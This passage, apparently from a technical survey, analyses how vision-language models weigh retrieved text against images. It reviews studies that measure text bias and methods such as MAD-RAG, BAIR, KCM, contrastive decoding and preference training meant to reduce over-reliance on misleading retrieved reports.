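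Weights fitted on blur and random words also worked for other kinds of damage. Barua and colleagues blacked out parts of the images and had a language model weaken the texts in steps. In one example, a sentence about skis with the name "Rossignol" clearly visible became one about partial lettering, then French equipment, and finally a skier with no brand mentioned. The weights predicted the results with an $R^2$ of 0.68 to 0.85, within 0.021 of the $R^2$ for weights fitted to the new data. So a model's bias appears fairly stable for a given kind of image, while the strength of the evidence changes.

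The predictions are about the probabilities of two fixed answers, which aren't quite the same as what a model would write. To check them, the researchers let the models reason before choosing between the two answers, and discarded cases where the choice changed with the order of the options. In the remaining cases, the choice matched the sign of $s$ 75% to 82% of the time, but only 63% to 69% of the time for the one-third of cases with the weakest preferences.

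Wording also affects these probabilities. Gemma3-4B gave the two candidate answers almost no probability until the researchers began its reply with "The answer is". It also has the lowest $R^2$, so the rule fits it less well than the other models.

### Evidence and weight in the same models

With undamaged inputs, the text's average evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image's for every model and kind of image. The weights varied in both directions:

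| Model | $\beta_T/\beta_V$, documents | photographs | scenes | Text evidence ÷ image evidence, documents | photographs | scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.06 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 1.36 | 1.40 | 2.66 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1.44 | 2.03 | 2.88 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.27 | 1.58 | 1.41 | 3.77 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 1.86 | 2.83 | 3.07 |

Qwen3.5-4B leaned towards the image on documents and towards the text on scenes, though it gave image evidence more weight on both. On documents, the text contributed an average of 0.542 × 4.357 = 2.36 and the image 0.820 × −3.029 = −2.48, so they almost cancelled out. On scenes, the text contributed 2.27 and the image only −1.17.

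Larger models seem to be less biased towards text. The weight ratios were all close to 1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.80 to 0.90 for Gemma3-12B. In both models, text evidence was still 1.2 to 3.0 times as strong as image evidence.

The models followed text largely because the text alone gave them a clearer answer. A bias towards text wasn't necessary to explain this, and it wasn't always present. But $e_T$ and $e_V$ measure how each source affects the model, not how informative it is. If too much text-only training left a model poor at reading images, its $e_V$ would be weak, and the rule would count this as weak evidence rather than bias. On undamaged inputs, the models preferred the intended answer 92% to 96% of the time with only the text, but 69% to 91% with only the image. Some of those images were ambiguous, and the models probably misread others.

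A model could also trust text too much in general. If a source gives the right one of two answers with probability $r$, its evidence should count for $\log\frac{r}{1-r}$. Text that is right 80% of the time should therefore count for 1.39. Even after weighting, the smallest average contribution from text in this experiment was 2.27, which would be appropriate for a source that is right about 91% of the time. The comparison is rough because the researchers average the log-probabilities over the tokens of each answer. Still, a ratio $\beta_T/\beta_V$ near or below 1 doesn't show that a model gives text only as much influence as it deserves.

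### Making either source less certain

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, had reached a similar conclusion by measuring uncertainty. They tested six LLaVA and Qwen-VL models on questions about the colour of a shape. The hardest images had a small target among 70 other shapes. An easy text might say that the square is blue, while a harder one might say that it is the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings.

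They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's answer, which is 0 when the model is certain. With $H_t$ for the text alone and $H_v$ for the image alone, the relative uncertainty is

$$\Delta H = \frac{2(H_t - H_v)}{H_t + H_v}$$

$\Delta H$ is negative when the model is more certain about the text than the image. In all six models, the share of answers that followed the text fell steadily as $\Delta H$ rose. Zhang and colleagues define a model's balance point as the value of $\Delta H$ at which it follows each source half the time, and they treat this as the model's inherent preference. The Qwen models had negative balance points, so the text had to be clearly easier than the image before they followed it as often. The LLaVA models' balance points were near or above zero.

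The balance point separates a model's preference from the difficulty of the test. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL because more of the test images were easy for it, even though Qwen2.5-VL had the more negative balance point.

However, a model's balance point moved considerably when Zhang and colleagues used other datasets, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. The formula also gives the same value, −1, for entropies of 0.01 and 0.03 as for 0.5 and 1.5, although the model is nearly certain about both sources in the first case and unsure about both in the second. The two methods can also disagree about the same family of models. Zhang and colleagues found a strong preference for images in Qwen2.5-VL, while Barua and colleagues found that the 3B version gave text more weight and the 7B version weighted text and images about equally.

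These are the figures behind the sharp switch that *Beyond Modality Preference* reports for blurred images, in per cent, for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Image | Correct from the image alone | Image's answer, conflicting text added | Text's answer, conflicting text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.40 | 47.25 | 42.20 |
| Light blur | 84.10 | 40.00 | 49.25 |
| Medium blur | 77.35 | 14.10 | 73.95 |
| Heavy blur | 65.10 | 3.20 | 84.65 |

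With heavy blur, the model could still answer about two-thirds of the questions from the image alone, but it almost never gave the image's answer when the text disagreed. This could reflect a strong bias toward text, but it could also result from adding up the evidence with fixed weights. Suppose a negative total favors the image's answer, a positive total favors the text's, and blur weakens the image's evidence from −4 to −1. With the image alone, the model gives the same answer before and after blurring. If the text's evidence is 3 and both weights are 1, blurring changes the total from −1 to 2, and the model switches to the text's answer.

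Accuracy can therefore stay almost the same while the evidence gets much weaker. This makes Ghosh and colleagues' results on arithmetic problems and charts harder to interpret, because adjusting for lost accuracy doesn't ensure that the evidence weakened by equal amounts.

### What a retrieved passage is worth

The texts in these experiments usually describe the pictured scene directly, whereas a retrieved passage may be about another building or another patient. We can estimate what such a passage should be worth. Let $c$ be the probability that it is about the pictured subject, and suppose there are $k$ equally likely answers. If the passage is about the right subject, it gives the right answer. If it isn't, it gives each answer with probability $1/k$, whatever the truth. The passage's evidence for the answer it gives, against any one rival, is then

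$$e_T = \log\frac{c + (1-c)/k}{(1-c)/k} = \log\left(1 + \frac{kc}{1-c}\right)$$

| Chance that the passage is about the pictured subject | Evidence, 2 possible answers | Evidence, 10 possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.40 |
| 90% | 2.94 | 4.51 |

If the image's evidence is −1.5 and there are two possible answers, a passage should outweigh the image only if it has at least a 64% chance of being about the right subject. Another patient's report is not about this patient, so it is useful only to the extent that patients with similar-looking X-rays have the same disease. A model that treats the report's "no nodule" as a statement about this patient's X-ray gives the text far too much influence, even if it then combines the evidence correctly.

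Models can probably discount text that is openly about something else. In a control test, Zhang and colleagues asked about a square and supplied a sentence about a triangle. Across the model's layers, the leading answer rarely switched between the image's colour and the sentence's colour. The wording made that mismatch clear, but retrieved text can be about the wrong subject without showing it. A report on another patient's lungs can read exactly like a report on this patient's, and a model can tell that an article is about the wrong monastery only if it recognises the building.

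Recognition also breaks the assumption that text and image are independent evidence. Suppose a retriever returns articles about two monasteries, each naming a different founder. The text alone doesn't favour either founder, and neither does the photograph if the model never learned who founded the building. Both $e_T$ and $e_V$ are zero, so with no prior the additive rule predicts that the two answers are equally likely. But a model that recognises the monastery can pick the right article and be almost certain of the founder. The additive rule can't represent this because the photograph helps by showing which text to use.

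The additive rule may therefore fit less closely in retrieval, and it should fit less closely for a model that uses the image well. One could fit $\beta_T$ separately for passages about the pictured subject and passages about similar subjects. A model that compares the text with the image should give the second group much less weight. If the two weights were about equal, the model would be relying on passages whether or not they apply to the image.

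## Can the balance be corrected while the model is running?

Several methods change a VLM's attention or output probabilities while it answers, without retraining. They correct some of the errors that retrieved text causes, but none removes the problem. Some are designed for models that attend too little to the image, others for models that attend too little to the text, and both kinds have raised accuracy. Some of the largest improvements come from changing the text rather than the attention to the image.

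### Mixing attention from two copies of the question

Zhao and colleagues' full method, MAD-RAG, builds on the prompt described earlier, which places one copy of the question before the retrieved passage and one after it. The passage can't disturb the earlier copy's attention to the image, and MAD-RAG transfers some of that attention to the later copy in every layer and head.

Let $a_j^{before}$ be the attention that a question token in the earlier copy gives to token $j$, and $a_j^{after}$ the attention from the same word in the later copy. The new weights for the later copy are

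$$\hat{a}_j = \begin{cases} \alpha\, a_j^{before} + (1-\alpha)\, a_j^{after} & \text{if } j \text{ is an image token} \\ (1-\alpha)\, a_j^{after} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The main experiments use $\alpha = 0.5$. Suppose the earlier copy gives the image 0.6 of its attention, while the later copy gives the image 0.2, the passage 0.7 and other tokens 0.1. After mixing, the image gets 0.4 and the passage 0.35. The weights add up to only 0.8 because the method discards the earlier copy's attention to anything but the image. MAD-RAG therefore halves the passage's weight and raises the image's, and either change could improve the answers.

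The method raised accuracy over ordinary retrieval by 1.10 to 9.20 points in all twelve combinations of model and dataset in the main experiment. It also raised accuracy for seven other models, though GLM-4.5V gained only 0.17 points on InfoSeek. The method adds about 10% to the running time.

On OK-VQA, mixing itself accounts for 0.57 points of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 4.76-point gain and 1.06 points of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 1.11-point gain. The rest comes from repeating the question. The 0.57 points amount to about 29 of 5,046 questions. Zhao and colleagues report this breakdown only for OK-VQA, so it's unclear how much mixing contributed to the largest gain, LLaVA's 9.20 points on Encyclopedic VQA.

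The results for different layers also give little support to their diagnosis. They measured the loss of attention to the image in the last layer, but mixing only in the early layers worked slightly better than mixing only in the later ones (70.23% versus 70.10% for LLaVA, and 64.64% versus 64.12% for Qwen).

On InfoSeek, MAD-RAG helps LLaVA more as the number of passages grows, with both oracle and retrieved passages. With five passages from the CLIP retriever, it raised accuracy from 9.86% to 21.20%. Using one passage instead of five helped more, giving 24.21% without MAD-RAG and 27.32% with it.

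### What a 75% recovery rate leaves out

Zhao and colleagues also report that MAD-RAG corrects up to 74.68% of the failures caused by retrieval, meaning questions that the model answered correctly without the retrieved passage and wrongly with it. That figure is for LLaVA-1.5-7B on OK-VQA. The corresponding figures are 70.18% on Encyclopedic VQA and 44.44% on InfoSeek.

The recovery rate is measured only on questions that the model answers correctly without retrieval and incorrectly with it. Ordinary retrieval therefore scores zero, and no change to the model can lower the score. Turning retrieval off would score 100%. It would also lose every answer that the passage had corrected, but the recovery rate doesn't include those questions.

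For example, suppose retrieval makes 100 answers wrong and leaves 3,000 others correct. A method that corrects 75 of the 100 but makes 2.5% (75) of the 3,000 wrong has no net benefit. MAD-RAG had a net benefit on OK-VQA, where it raised overall accuracy by 4.76 points. That figure accounts for the answers it made wrong, including the cases described earlier in which the model had been answering correctly from the passage.

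### Restoring the mass and sharpness of attention

Jung and Wang propose Bottleneck Attention Intervention for Recovery (BAIR), which is meant to restore the attention that the image would have received without retrieval. The model first processes the image, instruction and question without the documents, and BAIR records how much attention each head gives the image at the last prompt token and how sharp that attention is. These values become the targets for the same heads when the documents are present.

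BAIR then adjusts the attention scores in three steps, again only at the last token of the prompt. It leaves the rest of text generation unchanged.

**Sharpness.** BAIR rescales the image tokens' scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiplies each score $z$ by its sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. This barely changes high scores and pulls very low ones towards zero. BAIR then multiplies the results by a number $\tau$. A larger $\tau$ concentrates attention on fewer image tokens, so a simple search of fewer than ten steps can find the value that gives the target sharpness.

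**Mass.** Adding the same number $\delta$ to every image token's score raises the image's share of attention without changing its sharpness. If $V$ is the sum of the exponentiated image scores, $T$ the same sum for text and $M^*$ the target mass, the shift needed is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{M^*}{1-M^*} + \ln T - \ln V$$

If $V = 2$ and $T = 8$, the image's mass is 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2. For a target of 0.5, the first term is zero and $\delta = \ln 8 - \ln 2 = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. This $\delta$ multiplies the image's sum by four, to 8, so the image's mass becomes 8/(8 + 8) = 0.5.

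BAIR has a setting, $\gamma$, that controls how far each image score moves towards its target. A value of 1 applies the full correction, lower values apply part of it, and higher values overshoot. If only the mass needs correcting in the example, $\gamma = 0.5$ gives a shift of ln 2 and a mass of 0.33.

**Position.** BAIR also lowers the scores of text near the start or end of the prompt if those scores are unusually high. It compares the average scores of the first and last fifths of the text with the average for the whole text. If the last fifth's average is higher by $\lambda$, a token a fraction $x$ of the way through the second half of the text loses $\lambda x^2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the final token loses 1 and a token three-quarters of the way through the whole text loses 0.25. BAIR treats the start in the same way. The text includes the instruction and question, so the penalty can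 lower their scores as well as those of the retrieved documents.

If retrieved text moves attention to the wrong part of the image, as Zhao and colleagues believe, the sharpness step could make the problem worse. The reference pass supplies a target number but no location, and the scores that BAIR sharpens come from the run with the documents. If that run attends mostly to a blank corner of an X-ray, BAIR could make the model concentrate on the corner even more.

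Jung and Wang's attention plots suggest that BAIR concentrates attention within the image, while MAD-RAG increases total attention to the image but leaves it spread out. That difference hardly affected the answers. On the chest X-rays, MedGemma scored 68.31% with BAIR and 68.03% with MAD-RAG, with reported standard deviations of about 0.7 points.

### Does restored attention restore the answers?

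Jung and Wang compared BAIR with MAD-RAG and three simpler changes. One is an instruction to trust the image over the text. Another, LongLLMLingua, uses an additional model to compress the retrieved text. The last, MS-PoE, changes how the model encodes token positions so that text in the middle gets more attention. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset, model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Instruction | MAD-RAG | Compression | MS-PoE | BAIR |
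|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, MedGemma | 63.76 | 66.33 | 65.38 | 68.03 | 65.66 | 67.17 | 68.31 |
| X-ray, CheXagent | 65.51 | 64.56 | 64.94 | 64.79 | 65.33 | 66.45 | 66.17 |
| FACET, Qwen2.5-VL | 84.91 | 84.34 | 84.38 | 84.41 | 84.36 | 82.00 | 88.56 |
| FACET, DeepSeek-VL | 90.24 | 90.89 | 90.47 | 90.86 | 87.76 | 91.82 | 91.02 |
| Satellite, SkySenseGPT | 68.90 | 65.74 | 66.59 | 66.18 | 69.97 | 65.36 | 66.31 |
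| Satellite, EarthDial | 93.13 | 91.28 | 92.51 | 91.64 | 94.38 | 94.69 | 91.72 |

(The paper also gives 84.20 for MS-PoE with Qwen2.5-VL, but its correction and degradation rates imply 82.00.)

BAIR beat ordinary retrieval in all six rows but was the best method in only two. Compression or MS-PoE was best in the other four, and neither tries to restore attention to the image. MAD-RAG did much worse here than in its developers' own tests, and no model except MedGemma gained more than 0.44 points from it.

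On the X-rays, BAIR weakened both the harmful and the helpful effects of the reports. MedGemma's degradation rate fell from 13.56% to 8.40%, but its correction rate also fell, from 28.00% to 24.25%. CheXagent shows the same pattern. This is worthwhile because degradation fell more than correction did, but it doesn't mean that BAIR can identify misleading text. When a report overturns a correct answer, it has to outweigh a correct reading of the image, often by a small margin. Weakening all retrieved text somewhat would therefore reverse many of these harmful changes before the helpful ones.

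MedGemma performed best at $\gamma = 0.5$, which restores the lost attention to the image only halfway. Full restoration worked less well, so some of the attention given to the reports is evidently useful.

BAIR's most impressive result, for Qwen2.5-VL on FACET, is also the hardest to explain. Because the articles are gender-neutral, undoing their effect should return accuracy to about its closed-book level of 84.91%, but accuracy with BAIR reached 88.56%. BAIR must therefore have done something besides repairing the harm from retrieval. It may have strengthened the image's influence beyond its normal level, as $\gamma$ above 1 is meant to do. Applying BAIR to the same model without any articles would test this. Jung and Wang also tuned $\gamma$ for each task and don't describe a separate set of images for choosing it, so some of the gains may be overstated.

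Telling the model to prioritise the image made little difference. The usual instruction for the X-rays told MedGemma to refer to the context, which could have explained its reliance on the reports. When the instruction was changed to say that the text contained distractors and that the model must ignore the text if it contradicted the image, the degradation rate rose slightly, from 13.56% to 14.13%. On satellite images, where the usual prompt already called the image the primary evidence, a stronger instruction raised accuracy by about one point.

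### Repairs and new errors on satellite images

Retrieval lowered SkySenseGPT's score by 3.16 points, and BAIR recovered 0.57 points. Up to 0.26 points of that recovery could come simply from fewer empty or garbled responses, which Jung and Wang count as wrong.

The published percentages are detailed enough to count what each method did to the 3,900 images. Ordinary retrieval spoiled 665 correct answers. The table shows how many of these each method repaired, and how many answers it spoiled that had been correct both without retrieval and with it:

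| Method | Repaired, of 665 | Newly spoiled | Closed-book errors corrected | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | – | – | 542 | 65.74 |
| Instruction | 165 | 158 | 568 | 66.59 |
| MAD-RAG | 156 | 151 | 554 | 66.18 |
| BAIR | 165 | 135 | 534 | 66.31 |
| Compression | 468 | 325 | 564 | 69.97 |

Compression repaired 70% of the 665 spoiled answers but spoiled 325 others, so the total fell only to 522. The instruction and BAIR each repaired 165, but the instruction introduced almost as many new errors. Much of the apparent recovery is probably just answers changing because the prompt or the computation changed.

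Compression still did far better than the attention methods, and only compression brought SkySenseGPT above its closed-book accuracy. This suggests that the retrieved text was the larger problem. Removing text leaves more attention for the image, but BAIR also gives the image more attention and achieved much less. The compressor may have cut words that made the distractors persuasive, or a shorter prompt may be easier for this model to handle. The compressor probably didn't pick out the correct paragraph, because the question doesn't name the type of scene. Deleting the same number of words at random would help separate these explanations.

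Adding BAIR to compression raised accuracy slightly more, to 70.79%. In the X-ray test, compression shortened the running time by 10% but more than doubled peak memory because it loads another model. BAIR took 10% longer than ordinary retrieval and used slightly less memory.

### Moving attention towards the text

By contrast, An, Nie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boosting Knowledge Utilization in Multimodal Large Language Models via Adaptive Logits Fusion* that VLMs often fail to use retrieved knowledge fully because they attend too much to image tokens, and because the knowledge in the text conflicts with what they learned in training.

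Their method, ALFAR, addresses each problem separately. It moves attention from image tokens to context tokens, depending on how relevant the context is to the query. It also separates the model's parametric knowledge from the retrieved knowledge at the output, then weights and combines them. An and colleagues report that ALFAR consistently outperformed earlier methods by large margins across several models and datasets.

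Zhao and colleagues found no such advantage. In their twelve comparisons with oracle context, ALFAR beat ordinary retrieval in five, did worse in six and tied in one. The results ranged from a loss of 5.31 points to a gain of 2.38, both on InfoSeek. Zhao and colleagues are a competing team, though they say they tuned each method or followed the official recommendations.

An, Nie and colleagues give more direct evidence for their diagnosis in a later paper, *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Vision Language Models via Knowledge Conflict Mitigation* (2026). They gave LLaVA-1.5 multiple-choice questions from InfoSeek. The model scored 39.2% without retrieval and 65.5% with a passage that always supplied the answer, although copying from the passage would have given 100%. They attribute the remaining errors to the model's persistent reliance on memory.

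Their new method, KCM, reduces attention to the image in heads that favour it and increases attention to the context in the others. It switches off a random 30% of the MLP neurons in the last layer, where they expect memorised facts to interfere. It also adds output scores computed from the context tokens. Finally, it combines the resulting scores $\ell_c$ with the scores $\ell_p$ from an ordinary run without context:

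$$\ell = (1 + H_p)\,\ell_c + (1 + H_c)\,\ell_p$$

$H_p$ is the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, without the retrieved passage, and $H_c$ is its uncertainty with the passage. The more uncertain the model is without the passage, the more weight the passage gets.

KCM raised accuracy, but the pattern of gains doesn't fit the explanation well:

| Passage supplied | Contains the answer (%) | LLaVA-1.5 (%) | With KCM (%) | Gain |
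|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen to be correct | 100 | 65.5 | 71.2 | 5.7 |
| Retriever's top result | 58.4 | 52.0 | 58.7 | 6.7 |
| Retriever's second result | 10.6 | 38.8 | 44.9 | 6.1 |

The gain from KCM was almost the same when only about one passage in ten was useful. It should have been much smaller if KCM worked mainly by helping the model use correct text.

Random sampling may account for part of KCM's improvement. LLaVA sampled its words according to their probabilities, so it sometimes gave a less likely answer. Both weights in KCM's formula are at least 1, so when the two runs agree, adding their scores at least doubles the gap between the leading answer and its rivals. LLaVA is then less likely to pick a rival, whatever the passage contains. Sampling can't be the whole explanation, because KCM also improved results with greedy decoding, which involves no randomness.

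### Changing the output probabilities

Contrastive decoding leaves attention alone and changes the scores of the possible next words. Context-aware decoding (CAD), designed for text-only models, runs the model with and without the retrieved text and exaggerates the difference:

$$\ell_{CAD} = (1 + a)\,\ell_c - a\,\ell_p$$

If a passage raises a word's score from 1 to 3, setting $a = 0.5$ raises it to 4. AdaCAD adjusts the strength of this correction according to how much the probabilities with and without the passage differ. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) instead compares the original image with a distorted copy, to favour words that depend on the image.

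This table gives the change in accuracy from ordinary retrieval, in points, from Zhao and colleagues' tests with oracle context:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, OK-VQA | Encyclopedic VQA | InfoSeek | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, OK-VQA | Encyclopedic VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD-RAG | +4.76 | +9.20 | +6.18 | +1.11 | +1.10 | +2.72 |
| ALFAR | −0.14 | −0.69 | −5.31 | −0.25 | +0.19 | +2.38 |
| CAD | +2.98 | +0.99 | −4.95 | +1.65 | −4.32 | −1.59 |
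| AdaCAD | +1.55 | +0.80 | +2.44 | −4.96 | −6.56 | +0.62 |
| VCD | −0.98 | −0.69 | −0.15 | −0.63 | −7.22 | +1.27 |

Zhao and colleagues tuned CAD's $a$ to −0.2. If they used the formula with its usual signs, the combined score is $0.8\,\ell_c + 0.2\,\ell_p$, which blends in some of the closed-book answer and so weakens the influence of the retrieved text instead of strengthening it. On OK-VQA, this blend beat MAD-RAG for Qwen2.5-VL-7B without any change to attention, but on LLaVA-1.5-13B it took three to four times as long as ordinary retrieval.

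If the only problem were that the image had too little influence, VCD should have helped, but it lowered accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, VCD may have harmful side effects that hide any benefit. *ClearSight* (2025) reports that VCD reduced the quality of image descriptions on the NoCaps benchmark by roughly 19% and halved the model's speed.

These methods did much better in other tests. In the KCM paper, CAD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on OK-VQA from 46.17% to 56.43%, and VCD raised it to 57.80%. Those tests used random sampling and the retriever's top passage, while Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding and oracle passages. The KCM paper also applied a rule that excludes improbable words. If ordinary decoding lacked this rule, part of the ten-point gain may come from not sampling improbable words, which greedy decoding avoids anyway.

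### Different questions, different repairs

The two diagnoses partly differ on what attention to the image means. The KCM paper describes heads that attend mostly to the image as "parametric heads", which use the image to draw on memorised knowledge. Zhao and colleagues treat the same attention as carrying visual evidence. Both can be right, because an X-ray shows the nodule itself, while a photograph of a monastery only identifies the building, and the model has to recall the facts about it.

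CAD's results fit this division. Blending in the closed-book answer helped all four models on OK-VQA, where they answered about 60% of questions correctly without retrieval. It hurt all four on InfoSeek, where their closed-book accuracy was between 8% and 20%. CAD's InfoSeek scores for the two sizes of LLaVA are identical, which may be a copying error, but the Qwen models show the same pattern. Reducing the influence of retrieved text helps when the model has a good answer without it, which it usually doesn't on InfoSeek.

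MAD-RAG also seems to correct some under-use of text, although its developers designed it to protect the model's use of the image. On InfoSeek, it gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a net gain of about 291 correct answers. Without retrieval, the model had answered about 377 questions correctly. Even if ordinary retrieval had made it get all 377 wrong, recovering 44.44% of them would account for just 168 of the gained answers. At least 123 must therefore come from questions that the model got wrong both with and without ordinary retrieval. Since the model had no correct closed-book answer to restore on those questions, the most likely explanation is that repeating the question after the passages helped it find the answer in them.

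ALFAR fits this division less well. It should have done well on InfoSeek, where the models most need the text, but there it helped only one of the four models and hurt both sizes of LLaVA. The models may under-use the text, and ALFAR may still be an unreliable remedy, since giving text more attention doesn't ensure that the model finds the right sentence.

Any fixed adjustment will be wrong for some questions, because the right balance depends on whether the passage applies to the picture. *CC-VQA* (Hong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tries to judge this for each question. In its sample of 10,000 InfoSeek questions, retrieval raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 16.82 percentage points, but the model then gave wrong answers to 10.53% of the questions it had answered correctly without retrieval.

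CC-VQA asks the model to write its own background passage, explain which visible features connect that passage and each retrieved one to the image, and then summarise where the passages conflict. If two articles describe similar mushrooms with different stems, for example, the summary directs the model to the stem in the photograph. CC-VQA also gives less space to sentences that seem irrelevant by advancing the position count by half a step per token instead of a full one, and it adjusts the output scores according to how strongly the sources conflict.

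Hong and colleagues report improvements of 3.3 to 6.4 points over existing methods on the same three datasets. Their method runs the model several extra times for each question and depends on the model seeing the distinguishing feature correctly. If the gain comes from comparing the passages with the picture, most of it should disappear when the model writes the explanations from a blank image.

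## Can training or selective retrieval prevent over-reliance?

Training can make a VLM much less likely to follow misleading text, though it can also make the model use correct text less. The improvements are largest on tests that closely resemble the training examples. Another approach leaves the model unchanged and trains a small program to decide when to use retrieved material. In the experiments described below, this raised accuracy by at most 3.4 points compared with always using retrieved material.

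### Teaching a model to prefer one answer

Preference training gives a model two answers to the same prompt and teaches it to rank one above the other. Xia and colleagues applied it to over-reliance in *RULE*, using a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). If $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

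Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer, $\pi_{ref}$ is the probability a frozen copy of the model, made before training, assigns to it, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss changes as the model's probabilities move away from the copy's.

Suppose an X-ray shows no nodule, and the model correctly answers "no" when asked about one, but answers "yes" when another patient's report is added to the prompt. The preferred answer is "no" and the rejected answer is "yes". With the report in the prompt, the model initially gives these answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The frozen copy gives the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training moves the model's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls to 0.588.

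Xia and colleagues found such cases by running LLaVA-Med-1.5 on 17,983 questions with and without reports, then keeping the 4,944 that it answered correctly without the reports but incorrectly with them. The model can learn how to treat the reports only if they are in the training prompt. The published loss doesn't show them there, but the discussion of the results implies that they were.

Based on the published accuracies, preference training alone cut the average error rate across three datasets from 29.8% to 17.0%, a relative fall of 42.9%. The over-reliance ratio, the share of errors that had been right without reports, fell by a relative 47.3%. If it fell from its average of 51% to about 27%, the reports turned roughly 15% of all answers from right to wrong before training and 5% after it, while other errors fell only from about 14% to 12%.

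Some of this improvement may have little to do with over-reliance. The model trained on thousands of true answers from the same datasets it was tested on, which could have made it better at reading the images. Its decoding settings matter too. On MIMIC-CXR, the trained model scored 80.14% with reports, while the untrained model scored 82.54% without them when it used greedy decoding. (*MMed-RAG* gives 78.32% for that greedy run, because the two papers swap the figures for two datasets.)

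### Choosing how many passages to use

*RULE* also includes a statistical test for the number of reports, $k$. Let $E_k$ be the error rate with $k$ reports on $n$ held-out questions, and $r$ the highest error rate that the developers will accept. The test asks how surprising $E_k$ would be if the true error rate were above $r$, and takes the smaller of two bounds:

$$p_k = \min\left(e^{-n\,h(\min(E_k,\, r),\, r)},\;\; e \cdot P\big(\text{Bin}(n, r) \leq \lceil nE_k \rceil\big)\right)$$

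$$h(a,b) = a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

The function $h$ measures how far apart two error rates are, and $\text{Bin}(n, r)$ is the number of errors that a model with a true error rate of $r$ would make on $n$ questions. With $m$ candidate values of $k$ and a tolerated risk $\delta$, the test accepts $k$ if $p_k \leq \delta/m$. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every accepted value has a true error rate of $r$ or less.

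For example, with 500 questions, an error limit of 25%, five candidates and a tolerated risk of 10%, $p_k$ must be at most 0.02. An observed error rate of 18% gives a $p_k$ below 0.001 and passes. An error rate of 22% gives a $p_k$ of about 0.18 and fails, because a model with a true error rate of 25% could score that well by chance.

Xia and colleagues chose the number of retrieved reports that gave the lowest error on validation questions. Before any preference training, this raised accuracy from 66.21% to 80.61% on retinal images and from 67.35% to 76.54% on MIMIC-CXR, but only by 1.47 points on IU-Xray. After preference training, it added another 2.3 to 3.8 points.

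The guarantee covers average error on new questions that resemble the held-out ones. It doesn't limit over-reliance directly, because a value of $k$ can pass even if it makes many correct answers wrong, as long as it corrects enough others. It also doesn't adapt to individual questions.

*MMed-RAG* instead chooses the number of reports for each image. It ranks the reports by their similarity to the image, $S_1, S_2, \ldots$, and stops at the first report $i$ for which $\log(S_i/S_{i+1})$ exceeds a threshold. With similarities of 0.60, 0.58, 0.57 and 0.40, the log ratios are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.35, so a threshold of 0.2 keeps three reports. This removes reports that match the image much less well than those ranked above them, but it always keeps the top-ranked report, which can be misleading even when its X-ray looks similar. The lung lesion described at the start entered the prompt this way.

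### Pairs with altered images

All of *RULE*'s training pairs come from cases where retrieval did harm, so none of them rewards the model for following a helpful report. *MMed-RAG* adds pairs from cases where retrieval helped, along with pairs meant to make the model use the image:

| Case that supplies the pair | Pairs from chest X-rays | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| With the reports, the model still gives the original answer after a noisy, unrelated image replaces the X-ray | 1,612 | Use the image |
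| The reports corrected a wrong answer | 1,989 | Use helpful reports |
| The reports spoiled a right answer | 1,235 | Resist misleading reports |

In the altered-image pairs, the preferred and rejected answers are the same word. If the answer is "no", the model should prefer it with the real X-ray and not with the noisy image. The loss therefore uses the altered prompt $x^*$ in its second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x^*)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x^*)}\right)$$

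If both terms used the real X-ray, they would always cancel and the model would learn nothing.

*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) objects to losses that compare different images in this way. DPO's derivation assumes that each answer has a hidden reward

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

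where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. It cancels when two answers share a prompt, but two different images leave $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\log Z(x^*)$ behind. *MMed-RAG*'s loss omits this term, so it isn't exactly what the theory justifies. Lowering it still makes the answer more probable with the real image relative to the altered one.

After training, the copy-reference rate in the noisy-image test fell from 55.08% to 28.19%, and the over-reliance figure fell from 43.31% to 8.38%. But the noisy-image test uses the same kind of altered image as the training, which Xia and colleagues describe as almost entirely random noise. The model may have learned to answer differently when the image is noise, without learning to check a readable X-ray against a report. GPT-4o, which did not have this training, had a copy-reference rate of 12.54%.

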